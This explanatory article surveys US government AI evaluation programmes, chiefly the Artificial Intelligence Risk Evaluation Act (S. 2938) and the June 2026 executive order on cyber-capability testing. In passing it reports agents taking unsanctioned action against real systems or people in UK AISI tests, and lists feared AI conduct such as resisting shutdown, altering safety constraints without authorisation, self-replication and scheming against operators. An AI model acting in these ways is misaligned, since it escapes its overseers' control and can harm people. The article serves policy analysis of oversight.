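# Scope and division of responsibility in government AI evaluation programmes

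## What government AI evaluation programmes do and how they differ

A government AI evaluation programme is an ongoing effort in which officials test or assess artificial intelligence systems and report what they find. The first programmes devoted to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, date from 2023. Some programmes test only whether a model can help someone break into computers, while others extend to discrimination or employment. Companies can choose whether to join some programmes but have legal duties under others.

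US federal law defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). This covers both chatbots and programs that rank job applicants. Evaluators usually distinguish between models and systems. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) defines a model as the set of technical components apart from any deployment, and a system as a model used in an application. One model may therefore be part of a hospital's note-taking tool, a bank's fraud filter and thousands of other products.

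### Testing a model, auditing a use, measuring an effect

"Evaluation" covers several activities, and much of the disagreement about government programmes comes from people who have different ones in mind.

Staff test a model by giving it tasks and scoring the results, often before anyone knows who will use it or for what. One common method is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of problems that a computer both sets and marks. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance on these tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It divides the work into choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the scores. NIST concedes in the guidance that benchmarks cannot meet every aim, and suggests them particularly for evaluators who lack time, expertise or resources. In July 2026, NIST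 also unveiled a platform that grades models on data that only NIST provides, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Using exclusive data helps with a common problem with public benchmarks, which is that their answers may have been included in a model's training data.

Other tests need human participants. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it without one, and the difference in their results shows how much the system helped. Testers also evaluate agents, which are models that can run programs and act on other computers, and these tests can themselves cause damage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which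 agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

An audit of a use examines a particular system in a particular setting, such as the software one employer uses to sort job applications. The auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls this testing of outputs the narrow conception of an audit and describes it as well suited to gathering evidence of unlawful discrimination. Under the broad conception, auditors also examine how an organisation built and runs the system to find the causes of harmful outputs. Both kinds of audit are easier when a system has a single purpose, because auditors know what inputs it will receive and what it is supposed to do with them. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts such systems with general-purpose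 models, which have no single task to check.

Measuring AI's effects on a population requires data about people, such as who lost a job, whose benefits stopped, and how wages changed after firms in a trade adopted AI. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) use misinformation to show why testing the model cannot replace this data. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements, but whether readers believe them depends on who the readers are and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. Whether public trust in the media then falls depends on factors outside the product, such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. Weidinger and colleagues call capability testing critical but insufficient, and place labour-market effects in the outermost of their three layers of evaluation, alongside other effects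 on society and the economy.

Population data arrive late. The direct effects of a system may stay unknown until people have used it for some time, and until then evaluators must rely on forecasts or on experience with comparable technologies. Often nobody collects the data at all. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on ten years of community-led audits, complains that evaluators in rich countries study models while data on what happened to the people "scored, flagged, or advised" do not exist. It recommends studying outcomes rather than seeking access to the inner workings of models. That advice is persuasive for a welfare system that has run for years, but poor for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because evaluators would have to wait for an attack to observe the outcome.

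### The three domains

Governments most often ask AI evaluation programmes to cover effects on national security, civil liberties and the labour market, together or separately.

The national security domain concerns attacks on a country and its infrastructure. Schwab and colleagues list the risks of recent general-purpose models: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. For example, a criminal with little training could ask a model to find a flaw in a water company's control software. If the model found one and wrote code to exploit it, the criminal could cut off a city's water supply.

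Civil liberties include privacy, equal treatment and fair procedure when the state or another powerful body makes a decision about someone. In a typical case, a benefits office's fraud-detection system wrongly flags claimants from one ethnic group more often than others, and a family loses its income without any official being able to explain why. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) identifies law enforcement, immigration and public benefits as sensitive areas where government AI deserves closer scrutiny than routine office automation.

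In the labour market, AI affects jobs, wages and working conditions. An insurer might hand its claims work to AI agents and dismiss several hundred clerks, and pay might then fall for those still in the trade. A test of the model would record a success because the model did the work well, and the harm would appear only in employment records.

Some AI systems fall into more than one of these categories. A face-recognition system used by the police is both a security tool and a threat to civil liberties, and an AI system that monitors warehouse staff affects their privacy and their working conditions.

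### Five choices

Whoever sets up a programme has to decide which effects it covers, which agency hosts it, whether developers must take part, what happens after a bad result, and who sees the findings.

A broad programme's mandate covers several domains, while a single-domain programme's covers one domain or one risk within it. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is narrow even for national security, because its tests concern the cyber capabilities of models. The US Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift in federal attention from AI safety, in the sense of building human values into AI systems, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks. Its report *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is also the clearest short account of how the order settles the four choices other than coverage.

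Each host agency brings its own powers, skills and habits to an evaluation programme. Under the June order, the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, leads work on a classified benchmarking process, and the Treasury leads the creation of a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes several options for evaluating the government's own use of AI. Each agency could evaluate the systems it deploys, and the Government Accountability Office (the audit office of Congress) and agencies' inspectors general could check them from outside. NIST's testing centre could specify which evaluations each system needs. A central office could review the most important systems, much as the White House already reviews major regulations. In practice, new bodies are the exception. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions,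 none with a frontier developer of its own, and found that four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI.

Participation in the American scheme is voluntary. Companies may give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service points out that if a major developer declines, the government has a gap in its coverage. Bills in Congress would make evaluation before release mandatory for certain models. Of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the European Union makes evaluation mandatory for model developers.

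A bad evaluation result may lead to no action, a private conversation, conditions on release or a ban. The law does not require anyone to act on most evaluators' findings, and Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on their own findings. Governments can still act by other means, as when the Trump administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service lists this step separately from the voluntary process in the June order and suggests that Congress examine how it affects companies' willingness to comply.

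Officials can classify an evaluation's findings, share them with the developer, pass them to other agencies or publish them. Secrecy is justified when an attacker could learn from a report which model to use and how, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the work. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. NIST has also announced evaluations of several Chinese models with open weights, which it can test without the developer's consent because anyone can download them.

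Choices about participation, publication and the host institution constrain one another. If participation is voluntary, a programme's staff have a reason to keep results private, because a developer that expects bad publicity can decline to take part. Compulsory participation removes that pressure, but it requires legislation and a host institution with the authority to enforce it.

### Training compute as a threshold

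A law on frontier models has to specify which models it covers. Several do so by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six arises because, for each token, each parameter requires about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ operations. Under California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations counts as a frontier model.

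Legislators like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so a high threshold covers the models most likely to be dangerous. It also exempts small firms, which cannot afford training on that scale.

Compute is an increasingly weak proxy for a model's ability, because better training methods extract the same ability from fewer operations and developers can add ability after the main training run. Outsiders often have to estimate how much compute a developer used. Schwab and colleagues, for example, relied on published third-party estimates to place France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold. The June 2026 order uses a benchmark of cyber capabilities instead of compute to decide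 which models it covers. Compute is also of little use for identifying risks to civil liberties, since a small program that sorts job applications can discriminate even if its training took a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations.

### From 2023 to December 2026

The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, NIST made its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and an international network of institutes first met, in San Francisco. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name that February, and in June, according to NIST, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation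 (CAISI). Trump signed the order on cyber capabilities in June 2026 and an order on terminology on 29 September, then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October. *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the announcement followed a meeting with leaders of the largest AI companies. On 24 November NIST's centre, by then called CAISSI, opened a draft guide to uplift studies for comment until 22 February 2027.

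The name changed because the September order, Executive Order 14434, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". This can mislead readers of recent American documents, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical or future system far more capable than any human. In the order, it means whatever the existing statutory definition of AI covers, as Dickey (2026) explains in *AI by any other name?*. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

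Some of the results are odd. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, now states on its page *Super Intelligence* that it has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s. In the title of the November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), "SI" means AI of any kind. State laws and foreign governments still use the term "AI", so the same system may appear under both names.

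### The competing designs

There are five existing or proposed designs for government AI evaluation. A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bring all three domains into one programme. The June 2026 order puts national security agencies in the lead and limits them to evaluating cyber capabilities. CAISI and UK AISI are civilian testing centres that work with other agencies. A fourth design would leave civil liberties and work to the agencies already responsible for them. The European Union supervises general-purpose models separately from particular uses.

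Defenders of government AI evaluation programmes disagree about whether the same methods can measure effects on security, rights and employment. They also disagree about how a broad mandate affects an agency's attention, staff and money, and about who should have access to the models and the results.

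## One programme for all three domains: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, a bill to put testing of the most powerful AI systems under a single department. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. The programme would cover national security, civil liberties and the labour market. Developers would have to take part, and Congress would receive recommendations for permanent regulation based on the test results.

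### The case for a single host

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from his office, Sen. Josh Hawley called the risks of AI "unchecked and underreported" and said that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

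Blumenthal's phrase points to a gap. Suppose several agencies share the work and a new model can run an insurer's claims department unaided. Security testers have little reason to report this, because it does not help an attacker. The Labor Department would care, but it has no access to the model and learns of the change only when laid-off clerks apply for unemployment benefit. If one programme is responsible for every serious harm, its director is accountable for missing the job losses.

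A single host also simplifies access and reduces the risk of theft. A model's trained parameters, or weights, are its developer's most valuable property, and anyone who copies them has the model. Each agency that holds a copy is another target for thieves. With one host, the developer deals with one set of requests, and the government needs only one secure facility. Some tests would also serve more than one purpose. For example, a model that can work for days without help is more useful to a hacker and more likely to replace a clerk, so two agencies would duplicate work by measuring that ability separately.

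The bill states that the programme's purpose is to give Congress empirical data for overseeing AI. Legislators will have to weigh one harm against another, which is hard to do with reports from several agencies that tested different models at different times. A single programme could give them results on each harm for the same models.

Supporters outside Congress have also linked the domains. In FedScoop, Brad Carson, who leads a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the bill and called for oversight that "safeguards our national security, our families, and our workforce". In September 2026 Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), and more than a dozen others asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent evaluation of advanced models. They also asked for binding government safety standards, which go beyond anything in S. 2938.

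### What S. 2938 would require

The bill covers any AI system that a developer trains with more than 10²⁶ operations. The secretary of energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it in a joint resolution that becomes law. If developers learned to train models with dangerous abilities using a tenth of the compute, the department could not extend the programme to those models on its own.

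A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Companies fall under the bill as soon as they take steps to start a training run, before there is a model to test. They must participate in the programme and, when the secretary asks, hand over materials that may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
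- its weights
- its interface engine or other implementation
- detailed information about its training and architecture

Energy's testers would use these materials to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition has six parts:

1. a loss-of-control scenario
2. a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government will turn the system into a weapon
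3. a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
4. "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
5. scheming, in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it
6. an attempt at any of the above

The tests would be standardised and classified. Red teams, testers who act as attackers, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated criminals or hostile states. Their methods would have to be at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) expected in real use. Where feasible, outside assessors would also carry out classified assessments of the systems. The programme would give each participating developer a formal report identifying the risks and safety measures it evaluated.

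The secretary would also help Congress judge whether AI might reach "artificial superintelligence" and would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The term refers to AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, act on its own for long periods, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

Nobody may deploy a covered system without participating in the programme and supplying the required materials. Deployment includes selling access to a system and publishing an open-source version. The fine is at least $1 million a day, and a developer can incur it by refusing to participate even if it releases nothing. A company that built a commercial model and kept it for its own staff would therefore probably still have to take part.

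### One model's path through the programme

Suppose the bill becomes law on 1 March 2027, as a company called Northlight prepares to train a model with two trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, training will take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice the threshold, so Northlight is a covered developer before training begins.

The Energy Department has 90 days, until 30 May, to set up the programme. However, the duty to participate has no separate starting date, so for up to three months Northlight may have to join a programme that does not yet exist. On a strict reading, companies with covered models already on the market could not lawfully sell access to them in the meantime. A sensible secretary would accept a promise to join, although the bill does not provide for this.

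Northlight finishes training its model in the summer, and the secretary asks for the weights, code and training data. A red team finds that the model can discover and exploit a flaw in hospital software. Other testers use paired job applications and find that the model gives lower scores to applications with names common in one ethnic group. The model also completes most of a claims clerk's tasks without help. In October, Northlight receives a formal report on these findings.

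Northlight can release the model the next morning. The ban applies only to developers that don't take part, and the bill neither sets a standard for models to meet nor lets the secretary refuse a release. Some early press accounts suggested otherwise. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that developers would submit information for "testing and approval". Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* referred to required safety criteria and government clearance, neither of which is in the bill.

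Even so, a secretary might be able to delay a release, because the sponsors did not define participation. If the secretary decided that a developer had not participated until testing was complete, Northlight would have to wait for testers who have no deadline. That would give the department some of the power of a licensing authority without any criteria for using it.

If Northlight had refused to hand over its weights, it would have owed at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, and the bill sets no maximum.

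By 24 February 2028, 360 days after enactment, the secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight that draws on the test results. In it, the secretary must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, as well as any changes to agencies or funding that such oversight might need. The secretary must then update the plan at least once a year until the programme ends on 1 March 2034, unless Congress renews it. Northlight's results could therefore help shape a licensing law for later models.

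The public might see little of this. The tests are classified, the formal reports go to developers, the plan goes to Congress, and the bill does not require the department to publish any of them. In the press release, however, Blumenthal promised to provide "the public with the information necessary" to benefit from AI while avoiding its pitfalls.

### How broad the programme would be in practice

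S. 2938 is much more specific about security than about rights or work. Its definition of loss of control has seven branches, including changing safety constraints without authorisation and resisting shutdown, so testers would know what kind of behaviour to look for. The definition is arguably too wide, because one branch covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot that answers in English after its operator has told it to use French.

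They would have no such help with civil liberties or healthy labour markets, which the bill leaves undefined. Civil liberties might mean only a person's protections against the state, which would exclude a private employer's biased hiring software, or they might also include equal treatment by companies. A labour market could count as healthy because unemployment is low, wages are rising or people can easily change jobs, and AI might improve one of these while making another worse. An energy secretary could interpret either term more narrowly or more broadly than the previous one did.

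The word "and" in the fourth part of the definition causes a further problem. Read literally, it requires an incident to erode civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets together. If a model helped police track protesters but did not affect competition or jobs, that would not qualify. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and other parts of the bill support a looser reading. For example, the plan for Congress must assess whether AI systems could "threaten economic competition (including in labor markets)" or "undermine civil liberties", which the bill lists separately. Replacing "and" with "or" would remove the doubt.

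The plan's wording raises a separate problem, because competition is only one part of a labour market's health. Employers might compete fiercely for staff in a trade that AI was shrinking every year.

"Incident" is also an awkward word for some of these effects. An attack on a power station happens at a particular time, and investigators may be able to trace it to one model. But wages in a trade may fall over several years as hundreds of firms adopt products built on many different models, and testing any one model probably could not show how likely this was.

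The programme's specific tasks are also mostly about security. The bill directs the department to test against jailbreaks, employ red teams and recommend ways to contain dangerous systems. Its examples of what the plan should analyse include potential for use as a weapon, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decision-making and the automation of AI development. The secretary's clearest obligation on rights and work appears near the end of the plan's required contents, in the passage about competition and civil liberties.

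The Energy Department is the only agency with duties under the bill. The Labor Department does not have to supply employment data, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, does not have to advise on tests for bias. The energy secretary could ask them for help, but they could decline. The compute threshold also excludes most of the small, specialised programs used in hiring and benefits.

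The sponsors have tended to emphasise security when explaining the programme. Their launch memo, reported in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, gave loss of control and weaponisation by adversaries as its examples of adverse incidents. In spring 2026, Hawley told Raw Story, in *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, that the bill was "pretty modest" and was needed to track national security risks.

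The bill's sponsors designed a temporary programme to find out what permanent regulation should look like. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about definitions, because Congress knows too little about AI's effects on employment to write a good definition now, and a bad one might stop the testers from following up something unexpected. The secretary could also bring in labour economists or civil rights lawyers as outside assessors and ask for new powers in the first plan. These arguments are less convincing on the role of other agencies, because Congress could require the secretary to consult the Labor Department without anyone knowing the answers in advance. As the bill stands, a secretary could run an excellent security programme, add a short chapter on rights and jobs to the annual plan, and reasonably claim to have obeyed the law.

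### Why the Energy Department

The department runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, so it seems a more natural choice for testing dangerous technology than for work on discrimination or wages. Two earlier proposals argued for using the department.

In 2023, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, proposed that NIST and the Energy Department build shared testbeds, facilities for trying out AI systems under controlled conditions. According to the summary from his office, *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act*, the department has the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency and is the only one with enough computing power and data to build and test advanced systems. NIST would contribute its experience in managing AI risks. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who cosponsored the bill,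 later joined Hawley and Blumenthal on S. 2938.

The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate draft, cites the department's 17 national laboratories, which have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The department also operates classified computers that help maintain the nuclear stockpile, and it holds secret data on nuclear weapons. A tester has to know which of a model's answers about bomb design are correct, and few people outside the department are allowed to know. The case for having the department do the testing is weaker for biological or cyber threats, since other agencies have their own expertise.

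Under the 2024 draft, the energy secretary would run an AI risk programme in consultation with the secretaries of defense, homeland security and commerce, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency. The risks it would cover include help with weapons and malware, leaks of classified information, damage to public trust, and systems that deceive people or act against human intentions. Civil liberties and jobs are not on the list. Hawley and Blumenthal widened the mandate to include both and dropped the duty to consult.

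Conflict of interest is a serious objection to the choice of host. The same draft would have the department develop "best-in-class" AI models for science and national security, and states that the department already builds advanced models. Under S. 2938, the department would also hold private developers' weights, code and training data. A developer might worry that the department would use its methods in a government model, and the public might worry that a department keen to promote AI would be slow to report its dangers. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, one of the Energy Department's predecessors, and separated the regulation of nuclear power from its development.

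Defenders of the choice can reply that people who build advanced models are usually better at testing them, and that S. 2938 gives the department no explicit power to license a competitor's product. The laboratories also have long experience of guarding secrets. These points carry some weight, but S. 2938 has no rule on what the department may do with developers' materials. The 2024 draft at least required the department to protect the information it received from companies, as the law provides. A clause barring the laboratories from using evaluation materials in their own models would address the developers' worry more directly.

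Another objection is that the department's skills match only one of the three domains. Its physicists and computer scientists can test a model's knowledge of weapons, but determining whether a hiring system treats people unlawfully requires discrimination lawyers and statisticians, and measuring changes in wages requires economists with access to employment records. The department could hire or commission these specialists, but it would need money to do so, and S. 2938 authorises none. The 2024 draft would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. Most of its provisions concerned research, computing and model development, however, so the figure is a poor guide to what evaluation alone would cost.

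A more recent proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would use the Energy Department's laboratories without making the department the sole host. The laboratories would join NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies in setting hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on the department's categories for nuclear hazards. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to them. Their oversight would be "strictly focused on national security". The proposal would keep the department's most relevant expertise, but its scope would be narrower than Hawley and Blumenthal wanted.

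### What happened in Congress

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day the bill was introduced. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still listed that referral as the latest action. Blackburn had become a cosponsor on 19 March, according to PRIA, another tracking service.

Interest revived in September, after AI agents hacked into public websites and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of their companies' products. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued. The quoted parts of their letter cover hacking and frontier AI risks, but not jobs or civil liberties.

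On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after S. 2938 was introduced, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill for mandatory AI safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He sought unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, where Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 was waiting.

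Warner's bill would put an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would need safety plans and would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The reported terms include no separate role for the Energy Department or for the agencies that deal with labour and civil rights.

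Warner had deliberately kept the bill narrow. In the Senate, he called it "pared down" and argued that Congress might miss its chance to deal with the workforce, liability and national security if it did not get safety right first. Cruz replied that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that federal standards also had to address the growing variety of state AI laws. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and was working on another bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. One senator is enough to defeat such a request, so Cruz's objection is little evidence of how a vote would have gone.

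Warner had divided the work differently two months earlier. PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* describes a bill, S. 5061, under which NIST would host an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and developers would give the National Security Agency their model weights at least 21 days before release. The minimum fine would be $100,000 a day, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938. The draft text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that pose serious risks, with no compute threshold. In July, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) presented a package of bills that dealt with safety, workers and national security separately. Warner shares many of Hawley and Blumenthal's concerns but does not think one programme needs to handle them all.

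Several other proposals were circulating by then. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would also create federal oversight of frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. By 29 September, however, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety legislation had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

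Hawley was meanwhile also pursuing liability for AI companies. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Hawley called in the *Washington Post* for mandatory testing of models before release, on national security grounds. At a Senate hearing the next day, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he focused on making companies pay for damage caused by their agents, while Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Courts would apply this liability after an attack, whereas the Energy Department's programme was meant to warn of one.

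S. 2938 will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Hawley and Blumenthal would then have to reintroduce it. Warner has promised to keep pushing the bill that Cruz blocked. In September, according to Solender, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately proposed to party leaders that a Democratic House create a bipartisan select committee on AI in the new Congress. Such a committee could examine security, rights and jobs together even if Congress left the testing to separate agencies.

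## Security testing led by national security agencies: the US executive order of June 2026

While S. 2938 was in committee, President Trump set up a much narrower programme without Congress. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of testing AI models only for their ability to hack. Three days later the White House issued a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI.

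### The case for security agencies

Trump signed the order soon after a sudden change in what models could do. In April, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Anthropic instead shared a preview with 150 leading cyber defenders, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals or foreign governments learned of them, as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* explains. Other developers soon had models with similar abilities. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May the White House, which had promised to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

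To judge how dangerous such a model is, a tester needs to know what attackers can already do without it. Much of that knowledge is secret, so civilian testers without security clearances would have to guess. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American military ones, so its analysts may know that a hostile intelligence service has used a technique for years, in which case a model that reproduces it adds little to the threat. They may also recognise that a result that looks minor would defeat a defence that hospitals rely on.

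In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Ferren and Nguyen evaluate the order separately. Vinh Nguyen, who formerly led AI work at the NSA, argues that developers and security officials both have blind spots. Developers tend to see existential risks everywhere but lack the security experience to judge which ones officials can act on. Security officials also see risk everywhere, but lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones. Nguyen expects honest collaboration on testing to correct both errors.

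Security agencies also have buildings and staff suited to guarding secrets. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* proposes reducing the risk of theft by giving access to unreleased models only to vetted teams from agencies that deal with cyber defence, intelligence, the military and critical infrastructure. By this reasoning, every labour economist or civil rights lawyer given access adds to the risk, even if their questions are good.

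Support for an NSA role was bipartisan. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for the agency not to have the most capable hacking tools. The agency was already testing Mythos by then, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Himes also wanted the Commerce Department involved.

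Administration officials fought over that point. One person described the dispute between Commerce and national security aides as a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would no longer cooperate voluntarily and that other countries would regard the tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

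This objection is serious because the programme is voluntary, but the largest American developers have not rejected the programme so far. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all attended a White House briefing on it in August, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, although attending did not commit them to anything.

### How section 3 works

The third section of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a secret test of cyber ability and design a voluntary arrangement with developers. The order created no new centre and divided responsibility as follows.

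| Task | In charge | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
| Deciding which models are covered | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials |
| Forming the vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA |

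The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks. The Commerce Department already had a centre at NIST that tested frontier models, but the order only requires the lead agencies to consult it and does not name it among the advisers on which models to cover.

The agencies first use the classified benchmark to measure models' cyber abilities and choose a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) follows the usual reading of the order, which gives the NSA's director the final decision on designation. A stricter reading might let the director set the threshold but not rule on individual models. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

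Suppose Northlight, the imaginary company from the previous section, plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. It can ask the government beforehand whether the model is covered. If so, Northlight may let government testers use it from 1 September, on terms that protect its trade secrets. Northlight and the government also choose together which banks and power companies will be "trusted partners" with early access. Under the order, the 30 days end with release to these partners, not with public release as press accounts often suggest, so the public may wait longer.

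An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led opposition to that draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. The change also leaves defenders less time to prepare.

If the tests go badly, Northlight can still release its model. The section's last clause forbids using the section to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company can decline to take part but "can't decline the label". The NSA applies the label using a secret benchmark that the developer cannot contest.

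As Koopman says, the order provides no appeal, but it attaches no legal penalty to the label. The NSA also can't benchmark a model it can't run, so before release it generally depends on the developer's help. In August, the agency's deputy director spoke of many conversations in the industry but did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system, according to Defense One (2026).

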